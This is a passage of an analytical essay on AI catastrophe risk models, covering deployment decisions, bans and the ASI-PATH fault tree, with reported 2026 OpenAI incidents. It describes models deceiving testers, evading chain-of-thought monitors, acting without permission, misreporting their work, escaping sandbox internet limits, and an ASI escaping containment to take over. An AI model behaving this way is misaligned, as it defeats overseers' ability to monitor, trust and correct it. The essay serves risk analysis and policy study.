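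The last factor is deception. A misaligned system with long-term aims may have more opportunity to achieve them after release, which gives it a reason to pass its tests. Developers will probably see crude deception in weaker systems, but learning to catch it there may not help much with more capable systems. Carlsmith compares this to learning to spot a child's lies and then trying to spot those of an adult much cleverer than you. He is unsure how common such deception will be, because it requires a system that cares about being deployed and can avoid detection.

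### Error, gamble and pressure

These factors can lead a developer to release a misaligned system in three ways. The developer may wrongly believe that the system is safe (error), know the risk and accept it (gamble), or release the system because a rival otherwise would (pressure).

The made-up developer from the first section has a system that is misaligned with probability 0.4 and, if misaligned and deployed, causes a catastrophe with probability 0.4. If deployment brings a benefit of 10 and a catastrophe causes a loss of 100, the expected loss from deploying is 0.4 × 0.4 × 100 = 16, which is more than the benefit. A developer that knows these figures, counts the whole loss and has no rival will not deploy. Each row of the table changes one of those conditions.

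| Cause | What changes | Expected loss the developer attributes to deploying | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | Poor tests lead the developer to put the probability of misalignment at 0.2 | 0.2 × 0.4 × 100 = 8 | Tests that reveal the true probability |
| Gamble | The developer knows the risk but ignores the half of the loss that falls on others | 0.4 × 0.4 × 50 = 8 | Liability for the whole loss |
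| Pressure | If the developer holds back, a rival deploys an equally risky system half the time | 16 − 8 = 8 | An agreement that also binds the rival |

In all three cases the expected loss of 8 is less than the benefit of 10, so the developer deploys. A forecaster who only wants to predict deployment can treat the cases alike, but a government trying to prevent deployment can't. Better tests won't stop the gambling developer, which already knows the risk. Liability won't stop the mistaken developer, which already counts the whole loss but underestimates its probability. An agreement with rivals won't stop either of them, because neither has a rival.

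Liability doesn't prevent every risky deployment. A developer that takes the full loss into account might still think a cure for cancer is worth the risk. A government would need a ban or a licensing system to stop the deployment, because these take the decision away from the developer.

The causes can also affect one another. A developer racing its rivals has less time to test, so pressure leads to error. If a government makes only one company run expensive tests, that company may make fewer mistakes but fall behind rivals that don't have to run them.

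Carlsmith's reasons for his 40 per cent on Alignment difficulty include all three causes. He mentions systems that deceive their testers, developers that overestimate their ability to control a system, and externalities and competition that lead people to release systems they know may be misaligned. His reasons for High-impact failures include gamble and pressure again, because he expects the less responsible developers to go ahead and the others to feel pressure to follow. Neither figure shows how much of the probability comes from each cause. Two forecasters could agree on 40 per cent, one because of poor tests and the other because of a race, and they would then disagree about whether a government should fund better tests or negotiate with other countries.

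### Correction after warning signs

Carlsmith uses "correction" to mean noticing that a system is seeking power in unintended ways and preventing it from getting that power. This may be as simple as shutting down a system in the laboratory after it tries to open a Bitcoin wallet, or it may require removing a system that has copied itself onto an unknown number of computers. The difficulty depends partly on technology, but people also have to decide to act, and this second human choice affects his probabilities for both High-impact failures and Disempowerment.

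People can leave a system uncorrected by mistake. If a developer penalises a system's lies during training, the system may learn to avoid only the lies that the developer would detect. The warning signs then stop, but the problem remains. Carlsmith expects fewer warning signs from more capable systems, whether or not anyone has made them safer, because they can better predict what people will notice. Some may behave well until long after release, when seeking power is less risky for them, so a period without incidents is weak evidence of safety.

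People may also see the problem and decide that stopping it would mean giving up too much. In an extreme case, the only way to remove a system might be to shut down the internet or destroy every existing computer. Carlsmith considers the possibility that people would share power with the system instead. He thinks the situation would already be dire by then, and doubts the arrangement would be stable.

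Pressure from careless rivals can keep the problem from being corrected even when every reasonably cautious developer knows the danger. Carlsmith compares this with climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, and a consensus began to form in the 1980s, but emissions are still a problem. The comparison may be too pessimistic, since harm from AI could be more immediate and easier to trace to its source.

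The remedies are similar to those for deployment, but they involve more people. A developer can cancel a release by itself, whereas withdrawing a widely used system may require cooperation from thousands of customers or from governments in several countries. Independent investigators with access to a company's records could reduce errors. A regulator with the power to order a shutdown could counter a gamble, as could a government that compensates companies for recalling a product. Countering pressure requires a rule that makes everyone stop at once.

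The two choices also affect each other, because a developer that expects to be able to correct a system has less reason to hold it back. In the worked example, suppose that better emergency plans halve the probability that a deployed misaligned system causes a catastrophe, from 0.4 to 0.2. If deployment is a chance node with its original probability of 0.65, the overall risk also halves, from 0.104 to 0.052. But if the well-informed developer is free to decide, its expected loss from deploying falls from 16 to 8, below the benefit of 10, so it now deploys and the risk rises from 0 to 0.08. The effect is unusually large because this developer was already close to changing its mind. A model with a fixed probability of deployment would leave out this effect.

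### What OpenAI and Anthropic decided in 2026

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic made several public decisions of the kind that Carlsmith describes. These decisions give some evidence about how developers behave when they find a danger, but we can't use them to estimate how likely the deployment premise is. There are only a few of them, the companies reported much of the evidence, and none involved a system known to be able to disempower humanity. The record is also biased towards problems that somebody noticed, since a release made in error looks like any other release until something goes wrong.

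OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, sets levels of dangerous capability and requires safeguards for each. In August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model in development, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. The company slowed work on Astra until it had the safeguards its policy required, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported.

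OpenAI also stopped some training after the Hugging Face hack. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful behaviour) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Smaller-scale training continued, but OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. It said the cost and delay to its research were great. Monitoring alone increased the computing power needed for the monitored work by roughly 20 per cent.

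OpenAI's two-week pause shows that at least one leading developer was willing to accept some cost and delay. But Carlsmith's argument covers the period up to 2070, and a two-week pause hardly changes the probability of deployment by then unless the developer uses the time to make the system safer. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards during the pause, which matters more to the premise than the length of the delay.

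On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the model's Critical rating. This means that, with the right tools and access, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released the model two days later as GPT-6 Astra, but initially allowed only a group of testers to use its most advanced cybersecurity functions. The rating measures the model's capabilities, so the release doesn't mean that OpenAI knowingly deployed a misaligned system.

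A yes-or-no deployment node can't represent this decision well, because OpenAI released the model with restrictions. In the worked example, a restricted release would set the probability of deployment to 1 but lower the probability that deployment leads to catastrophe, so a modeller who recorded only the release would miss the effect of the restrictions.

OpenAI judged that its safeguards reduced the risk enough, and some of its evidence supported that. When testers tried to get around the models' restrictions on cyber requests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), in a simulation with over 54,000 of its own coding tasks, monitors raised about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour with Astra as with Sol.

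The same document disclosed a reason to doubt OpenAI's monitors, which rely partly on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while working. Astra was better than Sol at controlling what it wrote there, and when testers instructed it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. The UK's AI Security Institute also found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. OpenAI knew when it released Astra that its monitoring was less reliable when the model tried to evade it. If the monitoring failed in use, the release would look at least partly like a gamble, though one the company thought was worth taking.

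The clearest example of restraint came at the end of September, when OpenAI shelved its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In tests, the model sometimes continued working without asking permission and didn't accurately report what it had done. Rai (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that it was also more deceptive than its predecessor. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between making a model persistent and keeping it within its authorised limits.

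Here the developer found signs of misalignment and held GPT-6.1 back, as a sceptic about the deployment premise would predict. But those faults also made it a worse product, since customers want an assistant that follows instructions and reports its work honestly. Carlsmith already expects developers to hold back systems like that. A harder test would be a system that satisfies its users but has a fault only safety researchers can see.

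OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, about seven weeks after shelving its predecessor, GPT-6.1. According to the company's safety report, quoted in thezvi's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 partly because of a similar fault. Because the comparison is with GPT-6 rather than GPT-6.1, we can't tell whether OpenAI had mostly fixed the fault or had decided to accept some of it.

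GPT-6.2 also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested and was better at evading monitoring in some tests. Both changes make tests and monitoring less reliable guides to what a model will do in use, so errors become more likely. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reported that OpenAI tightened the default limits on cybersecurity help, which made the model less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted security work. The company was still willing to give up some usefulness for safety.

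Evidence of pressure is less direct. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic competing fiercely for business customers, and notes that GPT-6.2 came out days before Anthropic's stock market debut. That doesn't show that competition caused the release or affected its timing. The heads of both companies had called for slower development. We would expect this from developers that want to slow down but not alone, but developers could also easily say it without wanting to slow down if they didn't expect their rivals to stop.

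In February 2026 Anthropic removed its pledge to pause from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments, but later that year it paused some of its training environments. Removing the pledge left the company freer to continue where it had previously promised to stop, so a forecaster who had relied on the pledge should raise the probability of deployment somewhat. The later pause is a reason not to raise it too far, since a company can stop without having promised to.

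The Hugging Face hack was also a warning shot in Carlsmith's sense, so it gives some evidence about correction. OpenAI added monitoring and isolated its research systems more strictly. It also built tests based on the incident, to see whether a model given very hard problems would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the problems. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56 per cent of the tests, while GPT-6 Astra never did. That may be a real improvement, but thezvi describes GPT-6 Astra as highly aware of being evaluated, so it may have recognised the tests. Carlsmith expects this difficulty with fixes that remove the visible behaviour.

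On 20 September, another OpenAI research model got past the restrictions on its internet access during training and reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system alerted staff after 15 minutes, and they stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. In July the company had taken a week to learn of the hack. The incidents differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that OpenAI had become better at detecting such failures, though not yet at preventing them.

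OpenAI then paused training and tool use for its most capable models and had AI agents look for ways out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

METR and Redwood Research, two outside organisations that evaluate AI safety, reported in October that an earlier review had uncovered another flaw, which agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said that it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations hadn't verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Independent checks could show whether the repairs work,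 which would make a company less likely to go ahead in the mistaken belief that its safeguards are sound. To stop it from going ahead as a gamble or under pressure, somebody outside the company would also need the authority to keep training paused until the reviewers were satisfied.

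## Bans, regulation and war as factors in a product

Governments could go further than pausing one company's training and ban dangerous AI research altogether. None of Carlsmith's six premises is specifically about that choice, but two later calculations include separate factors for such choices. One multiplies the chances that each of humanity's ways of surviving AI will fail, and a ban is one of those ways. The other estimates the chance that transformative AI will arrive by 2043, and includes regulation and war as possible causes of delay.

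### Four survival stories

*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) starts from an argument with two premises about the next few thousand years. The first is that AI systems will keep improving until they are extremely powerful, and the second is that if they do, they will destroy humanity. "Destroy" covers near-extinction and a future in which people can no longer make meaningful choices, but not one in which AI systems govern and leave people a good deal of personal freedom.

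Humanity survives if either premise is false. The first premise, that AI will become extremely powerful, is false if scientific barriers prevent it (a technical plateau) or if humanity bans the research needed (a cultural plateau). The second, that extremely powerful AI will destroy humanity, is false if the systems' goals give them no reason to do so (alignment), or if people can reliably detect and disable the systems that do have a reason (oversight).

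People debating AI risk usually assume that humanity will survive and ask what could go wrong. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh points out in a commentary that in this model, humanity is destroyed by default unless something prevents it. A sceptic therefore has to say which survival story they rely on.

Doom requires all four stories to fail:

P(doom) = P(no technical plateau) × P(no ban | no technical plateau) × P(alignment fails | no plateau or ban) × P(oversight fails | no plateau or ban, and alignment fails)

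Cappelen and colleagues compare humanity's chance of survival to tossing up to four weighted coins, where a single head is enough. The probability given to each survival story assumes that the earlier ones have failed, so the figure for a ban applies to a world where dangerous AI is technically possible.

They try several sets of figures. The last column of the table is calculated from these figures and shows how many percentage points the probability of doom would fall if a ban were 10 points more likely.

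| | Technical plateau | Ban | Alignment | Oversight | Doom | Effect of 10 points on the ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% | 0.01 |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% | 1.25 |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% | 2.7 |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% | 6.8 |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% | 7.3 |

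A further character, the hesitant pessimist, gives every story between 5 and 25 per cent, which puts doom between 32 and 81 per cent. (The paper prints 24 for the lower end, apparently by mistake, since 0.75⁴ is about 0.32.)

Cappelen and colleagues conclude that anyone who isn't very confident in the survival stories should put the chance of doom at 5 per cent or more. For example, a person who gives the two plateaus a combined chance of 80 per cent must also give alignment and oversight a combined chance of at least 75 per cent to keep doom at or below 5 per cent. But the paper's arguments show only that each story faces obstacles, not how likely each one is, and even odds on any four questions multiply to 1 in 16. Soares objected to multiplying Carlsmith's premises for the same reason.

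The list of stories may also be incomplete. The philosopher Leonard Dung suggested that AI systems with good aims might restrain those with bad ones, and argued that the method gives only an upper bound on the risk. In their replies to critics, Cappelen and colleagues accept this in principle but doubt that the overestimate is large. But a fifth story with even odds would lower the moderate optimist's figure to 3.1 per cent, which could matter for their conclusion.

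### How far a ban moves the result

If each of the other three stories has a 50 per cent chance and a ban has probability b, the probability of doom is 0.125 × (1 − b).

| Chance of a ban | 0% | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doom | 12.5% | 11.25% | 9.4% | 6.25% | 3.1% | 1.25% | 0% |

A ban that is certain to happen lowers the risk by 12.5 percentage points compared with no ban. For the pessimist, who thinks the other three stories are much less likely, it would lower the risk by 72.9 points. Two people who agree on how likely a ban is can therefore still disagree about whether its benefits outweigh its drawbacks.

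### Why a ban is hard

In this model, a ban has to stop everyone from building dangerous systems for thousands of years. Cappelen and colleagues consider several versions. Governments could allow today's systems and forbid stronger ones, though the line would be fuzzy. More radically, they could outlaw machine learning, or even programming languages. They might enforce the ban through treaties like those on chemical weapons, or by monitoring the scarce chips that large models need. A strong taboo, like the one against human cloning, could also help.

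One obstacle is that people disagree about whether AI threatens humanity's survival. The paper quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who said in 2024 that there was no emergency yet, only a line on a graph that he and a few others believed in. Another obstacle is that companies and governments want AI's benefits. Giving AI up gets harder as it becomes part of the economy and daily life, and Cappelen and colleagues call the stages of this process points of no return.

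Even if all governments thought AI too dangerous, they might fail to agree on a ban, because each would gain by continuing to develop it while the others stopped. In their replies, Cappelen and colleagues argue that a ban in Europe alone would do little to reduce the harm, because the United States and China would continue developing AI.

They see three ways people might overcome these obstacles. First, public debate might convince governments, as it helped to end slavery, or rulers might ban AI to protect their own power. Second, AI systems might themselves persuade people to stop. Third, accidents might frighten governments into acting together.

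Small accidents are likely but probably wouldn't lead to a ban, while an accident big enough to cause one is much less likely. For a ban to follow, an AI system would also have to be clearly responsible, and the fault would have to be hard for engineers to fix. The Hugging Face hack met only the first of these two conditions, since OpenAI repaired its safeguards and went back to training.

The historical record is mixed. The Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships, and nuclear accidents made reactors harder to build. But road accidents kill over a million people a year, and governments still allow cars. Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge that none of their successful examples has held back a technology for close to a thousand years.

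If a ban's risk of collapsing were the same every year, that risk could be no higher than about 1 in 1,400 for the ban to have an even chance of lasting a thousand years. The yearly risk might fall as a taboo took hold, and governments could restore a lapsed ban before anyone built a dangerous system. The moderate optimist's 50 per cent still looks too high.

### What each story implies for policy

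If a technical plateau is coming, Cappelen and colleagues think safety work should concentrate on lesser harms such as misinformation. The oversight story is a reason to fund tools that detect and disable misaligned systems. The alignment story supports alignment research, but Cappelen and colleagues also suggest treating AI systems as partners, perhaps with rights, to give them less reason for conflict with people.

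Preventing an accident may also prevent the ban it might have prompted. In one example, a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Nobody then sees a need to halt research, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity.

Cappelen and colleagues recommend what they call accident leveraging, which means using any accident that happens to build support for a ban. They also see some reason to prefer liability after an accident to licensing before release, because licensing would prevent more accidents. They stress in their replies that they don't support causing accidents.

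Suppose, for illustration, that a frightening but survivable accident has a 40 per cent chance of happening and would raise the chance of a lasting ban from 20 to 70 per cent. The chance of a ban is then 40 per cent, and if each of the other stories has a 50 per cent chance of coming true, the chance of doom is 7.5 per cent. If better oversight halves the chance of the accident, the chance of a ban falls to 30 per cent. The chance that oversight succeeds must then rise from 50 to 57 per cent to keep the chance of doom at 7.5 per cent. A modeller who raised the oversight figure without lowering the ban figure would overstate the benefit of better oversight.

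Sterri and Skjelbred (2025), in *Automation and its Discontents*, see ethical and practical problems with relying on accidents to build support for an international ban, including that accidents might not happen in time. They would rather rely on the unrest that follows when AI takes people's jobs. Cappelen and colleagues reply that they know of no good example of labour unrest leading to a permanent ban on automation in an industry, although New Jersey still forbids drivers to pump their own petrol. They also argue that unrest tends to stay within borders, so angry American workers would have little influence on Chinese policy, and that rapid automation would make economies more dependent on AI even as it made voters angrier about it.

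### A forecast with regulation and war in it

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023), written for a contest run by Open Philanthropy, multiplies ten conditional probabilities to produce its forecast. Transformative AGI here means artificial general intelligence that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less.

| Step | Probability | Running product |
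|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 60% |
| They find a way for AGIs to learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| The cost of running an AGI falls below $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies produce cheap, capable robots at scale | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 1.06% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
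| AI itself does not cause a derailing delay | 90% | 0.67% |
| War does not derail progress | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% | 0.42% |
| A severe depression does not derail progress | 95% | 0.4% |

The technical steps account for most of the result. Their probabilities multiply to 1.06 per cent, so the forecast would be about 1 per cent even if nothing interrupted the work. The probabilities of avoiding the five possible interruptions multiply to 37.7 per cent.

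On the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter on the forecast asked what the 60 per cent for algorithms covered, since some later steps seemed to include similar failures. In a reply posted on their behalf, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders agreed that the technical factors were "massively correlated", but said the figures already allowed for this. The 46 per cent for chips and power, for instance, is conditional on the earlier steps succeeding, and would otherwise be much lower.

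The forecast dates from June 2023, and AI has advanced a good deal since. GPT-6 Astra's skill at hacking, for example, is a reason to raise the first factor. It doesn't refute the forecast, because Allyn-Feuer and Sanders said that AGI that was cheap but uneven, or superhuman but expensive, would fall short of their definition. Progress in cybersecurity is also weak evidence about robots or power supplies.

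If the first two steps were now certain and the other figures stayed the same, the total would rise only to 1.7 per cent. If running costs had also fallen far enough, it would be 10.4 per cent.

The government's choice matters more when the technical steps are more likely to succeed. With the 2023 figures, removing any chance of derailment by regulation raises the total from 0.4 to 0.57 per cent. If all five technical steps were certain, the same change would raise it from 37.7 to 53.9 per cent. So anyone who has become more confident about the technology since 2023 has more reason to examine the estimated 70 per cent chance of avoiding derailment by regulation, which barely affected the original answer.

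### The same ban in both models

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate the probability that transformative AGI arrives, while the survival model estimates the probability of doom. Regulation that stops AI therefore counts as a derailment in their calculation and a rescue in the survival model. If the chance that governments stop dangerous AI rises from 30 to 60 per cent, the forecast of AGI's arrival falls from 0.4 to 0.23 per cent. In the survival model, with even odds on each of the other stories, the probability of doom falls from 8.75 to 5 per cent.

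The two models define stopping AI differently. A moratorium from 2035 to 2045 would completely succeed in preventing transformative AGI by 2043, the date Allyn-Feuer and Sanders use, but would count as a failed ban in the survival model, which covers a few thousand years. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance of transformative AGI by 2100 at 41 per cent, so they evidently thought many of the obstacles were temporary. Their 30 per cent chance of derailment by regulation therefore can't be used as the chance of a ban in the survival model.

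A temporary ban could still save lives, even though it counts as a failure of the ban story in the survival model. Sterri and Skjelbred note that a ban also makes two of the other survival strategies easier. Suppose a ten-year pause were certain to happen and gave researchers time to raise the chances of alignment and oversight from 50 to 70 per cent each. With an even chance of a technical plateau and no permanent ban, the probability of doom would be 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 4.5 per cent. That is lower than the 6.25 per cent from an even chance of a permanent ban with the other three chances at 50 per cent.

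A delay in AI development does not always make people safer. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where most of the world's advanced chips are made, as an example of a war that could derail AGI. Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge that the United States and China might fight a nuclear war over the AI race before either had built a powerful system. Such a war would lower the forecast probability of AGI, but it would not count as doom by AI in the survival model.

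### What a single probability leaves out

A 50 per cent chance of a ban could mean that the United States and China are 90 per cent likely to sign an agreement and 56 per cent likely to enforce it once signed, or that they are 56 per cent likely to sign and 90 per cent likely to enforce. A government should spend more on tracking chips in the first case and more on diplomacy in the second. The single figure also omits when the ban would begin. A ban that would hold if governments adopted it today might collapse if they waited until hospitals and armies depended on AI.

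Whether danger makes a ban more likely depends on how the danger appears. In the example of the frightening accident, the chance of a ban was 70 per cent with the accident and 20 per cent without it, for an average of 40 per cent. The chance of doom was 3.75 per cent with the accident and 10 per cent without it. But Vredenburgh raises the possibility that the risk builds up slowly, without any single alarming development, and Cappelen and colleagues agree that this makes a ban politically harder. In that case the chance of a ban might stay low while the danger grew, and points of no return could even reduce that chance.

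*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop paper, concludes that analyses of catastrophic AI risk are hard to use directly for comparing policies. In a footnote, Cappelen and colleagues suggest a partial remedy, which is to estimate the probability of doom given a particular safety strategy, without guessing whether anyone will adopt it. In the even-odds example, the probability of doom is 12.5 per cent without a ban and zero if a ban holds. But a government can only attempt a ban, so it needs the probability of doom given an attempt. If one attempt in three succeeded, that would be about 8.3 per cent.

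## A fault tree with decision nodes: the ASI-PATH model

Barrett and Baum also separate an attempt from its result in ASI-PATH, their model of pathways to an AI catastrophe, released as a preprint in 2016. They draw five ways to reduce the risk as decision nodes, with arrows to the uncertain events that each might make less likely.

ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, an AI significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects. In the model's scenario, people build a "seed AI" that can improve its own hardware or software. During the takeoff, each version produces a more intelligent one until one is an ASI. The ASI gains a decisive strategic advantage, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for enough power to dominate the world, and uses it to cause a catastrophe such as human extinction. Barrett and Baum assume that losing control to an ASI is not a catastrophe in itself, though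 they acknowledge that people could dispute this.

### From the top event down

A fault tree traces an unwanted outcome, called the top event, back to combinations of causes. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, the first large-scale use of the method was a 1975 study of nuclear reactor safety.

Logic gates join the causes. At an AND gate, every event below must happen for the event above to happen, while at an OR gate any one of them is enough. If the events are independent, the probability at an AND gate is the product of their probabilities, and the probability at an OR gate is 1 minus the product of the probabilities that each event doesn't happen. Two independent events with probabilities of 0.5 each give 0.25 at an AND gate and 0.75 at an OR gate.

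In ASI-PATH, a catastrophe happens if an ASI gains a decisive strategic advantage AND acts unsafely. Each of these has three conditions below it, also joined by AND gates, so a catastrophe needs all six.

| Condition | What would prevent it |
|---|---|
| A takeoff to superintelligence is possible | Physical limits, or limits on what people can build |
| People build a seed AI | Every project fails, stops or never starts |
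| Containment fails | Something stops the takeoff, or stops the ASI from gaining power |
| Human attempts to make the AI's goals safe fail | Designers or trainers succeed |
| The AI doesn't make its own goals safe | Greater intelligence leads it to cooperate |
| Nothing deters the ASI | Someone convinces it that a catastrophe is against its interests |

Three of these conditions have further layers. The seed AI could be a complete emulation of a human brain, a design that is at least partly new, or something else, so an OR gate joins these options. The new designs include an AI with general human-level intelligence, an AI that specializes in AI research but is otherwise less able than a person, and a system based on only part of the brain. Brain emulation has an AND gate because engineers would have to scan a brain, translate the scan into digital form and then run the simulation.

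Containment can fail at two stages. First, the limits on takeoff may fail, whether the takeoff is hard (too fast for people to intervene) or soft (slow enough for them to intervene). Second, the finished ASI may have no containment or may escape it. Barrett and Baum describe the gate between the two stages as an OR, but their explanation fits an AND, since an ASI needs both to take off and to get past any containment. If each stage fails independently with probability 0.5, the overall probability of failure is 0.75 with an OR gate and 0.25 with an AND gate.

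The condition about human attempts to make the AI's goals safe has two alternative layouts. One sorts the attempts into three approaches: proving mathematically that the AI is safe before launch, training it with rewards and punishments during a soft takeoff, and anything else. Each approach can fail in five ways: nobody tries it, the theory is wrong, the implementation has errors, an adversary interferes, or something else goes wrong. Each failure can happen before or during takeoff, so this part of the tree has 30 events at the bottom.

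The other layout lists safety measures. Barrett and Baum don't know which gates to use there, so they mark them "AND/OR?". Designers might build four kinds of measure into a seed AI, including safe goals, stable goals and openness to later training. If any one kind is sufficient for safety, the design is unsafe only when all four fail, but if all four are necessary, a single failure makes it unsafe. If each kind fails independently with probability 0.5, the design is unsafe with probability 0.06 in the first case and 0.94 in the second. Barrett and Baum suggest giving each version of the gates a probability. Even odds would produce an average of 0.5, even though the answer is probably close to 0 or 1.

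### Five interventions

Barrett and Baum attach pieces of an influence diagram to the tree to show what steps people could take to address these events. An arrow leads from a decision node to an event near the bottom, and any change in that event's probability passes up through the gates. They say governments, companies, universities, funders, civil society and AI researchers could all take such steps, but they don't assign each step to an actor, so the table lists the actors their descriptions suggest.

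| Intervention | Who would take it | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Review boards that assess risky projects | Governments, or funders that can withhold money | Each route to a seed AI, and whether an ASI has any containment |
| Encouraging safety research | Governments, companies and foundations that pay for it, and researchers who set norms | Failures to make goals safe, before or during takeoff |
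| Enhancing human abilities, for example with brain-computer interfaces | Companies and research funders | Failures to limit a soft takeoff |
| Confinement, meaning restrictions built into the AI | Developers | Whether the ASI escapes |
| Enforcement, in which some AI systems stop others from gaining power | Developers of the first such systems | Whether the ASI escapes |

The arrows go to separate events because an intervention may work better on some events than others. For example, a review board could more easily stop a large brain-inspired project than an AI that emerges from networks people already rely on, such as the internet.

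None of the five interventions affects whether takeoff is possible, whether an AI improves its own goals, or whether anyone can deter it. They also don't affect a hard takeoff, which would be too fast even for enhanced humans. Barrett and Baum meant the arrows as illustrations, so a missing arrow doesn't mean that nobody could intervene.

### Human choices left to chance

Many human choices in the model are uncertain events, such as whether a laboratory builds a seed AI, although a board's decision to review the laboratory is a decision node. The developers may also omit containment because they can't provide it, think it wouldn't work, or want the ASI to gain power. They may not try to give the AI safe goals. A rogue employee, a competing team or a misguided government may interfere with the goals of an AI that someone else designed.

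A model built to advise the laboratory would represent most of these events as decision nodes. The tree as drawn is more useful to a regulator or funder, because confinement and enforcement are the only interventions that are mainly up to developers.

The diagram treats a developer confining its AI as a decision but a developer using no containment as an uncertain event, and no arrow connects the two. Anyone who turned the diagram directly into a calculation could switch confinement on and still get a substantial probability that the ASI has no containment. A modeller would have to add an arrow or decide whose choice the node represents.

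### A review board, switched off and on

The probabilities in this example are made up, not taken from Barrett and Baum. A government is considering a review board. Without the board, a dedicated project produces a seed AI with probability 0.5, and existing networks produce one with probability 0.2. The OR gate gives a combined probability of 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6. The board halves the project's probability to 0.25 but doesn't affect the networks, so the combined probability falls to 1 − 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.4.

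The board also requires containment. Without the board, developers omit containment half the time, and an ASI escapes from containment with probability 0.6, so containment of the ASI fails with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8. If the board halves the chance that developers omit containment, the probability of failure falls to 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.7. The limits on takeoff fail half the time in either case, so with an AND gate the probability for the whole containment condition falls from 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 to 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35.

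| Condition, given the ones above it | Board off | Board on |
|---|---|---|
| Takeoff is possible | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| People build a seed AI | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Containment fails | 0.4 | 0.35 |
| Human attempts at safe goals fail | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The AI doesn't make its own goals safe | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Nothing deters the ASI | 1 | 1 |
| **Catastrophe** | **8.6%** | **5.0%** |

The board lowers the risk by 3.6 percentage points. The risk would be 5.8 per cent if the board could only stop projects and 7.6 per cent if it could only require containment. A government with these estimates should therefore care more about the board's power to stop projects.

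### Where numbers could come from

The original paper treats each event as true or false and assigns no probabilities, because Barrett and Baum thought that estimating them properly would take much more research. The plan for the wider project, quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Researcher Seth Baum*, had been to quantify the risks and evaluate actions that might reduce them.

Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*, later put illustrative numbers on the six main conditions. They based three of the numbers on a disagreement between Bostrom and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. For example, Bostrom thinks an AI may hide bad goals until it is powerful, while Goertzel expects it to reveal them before then.

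| | Bostrom's arguments | Goertzel's arguments | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment fails | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.51 |
| Human attempts at safe goals fail | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.55 |
| The AI doesn't make its own goals safe | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.905 |
| **Catastrophe** | **51%** | **10%** | **25%** |

These figures are Baum and colleagues' readings of each man's arguments, not estimates that Bostrom or Goertzel gave. For convenience, Baum and colleagues set the probability of the other three conditions to 1, including the condition that people build a seed AI. The totals therefore assume that people make the choice a review board would try to change. Baum and colleagues note that it is not certain anyone will build a seed AI, and that 25 per cent may be too high by several orders of magnitude.

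To inform a real decision, an analyst would need a probability for each event, a list of options, including doing nothing, and a statement of what the decision-maker wants to achieve. Barrett and Baum (2017), in *Risk Analysis and Risk Management for the Artificial Superintelligence Research and Development Process*, recommend asking AI experts about a model's structure and specialists in technological forecasting about its numbers.

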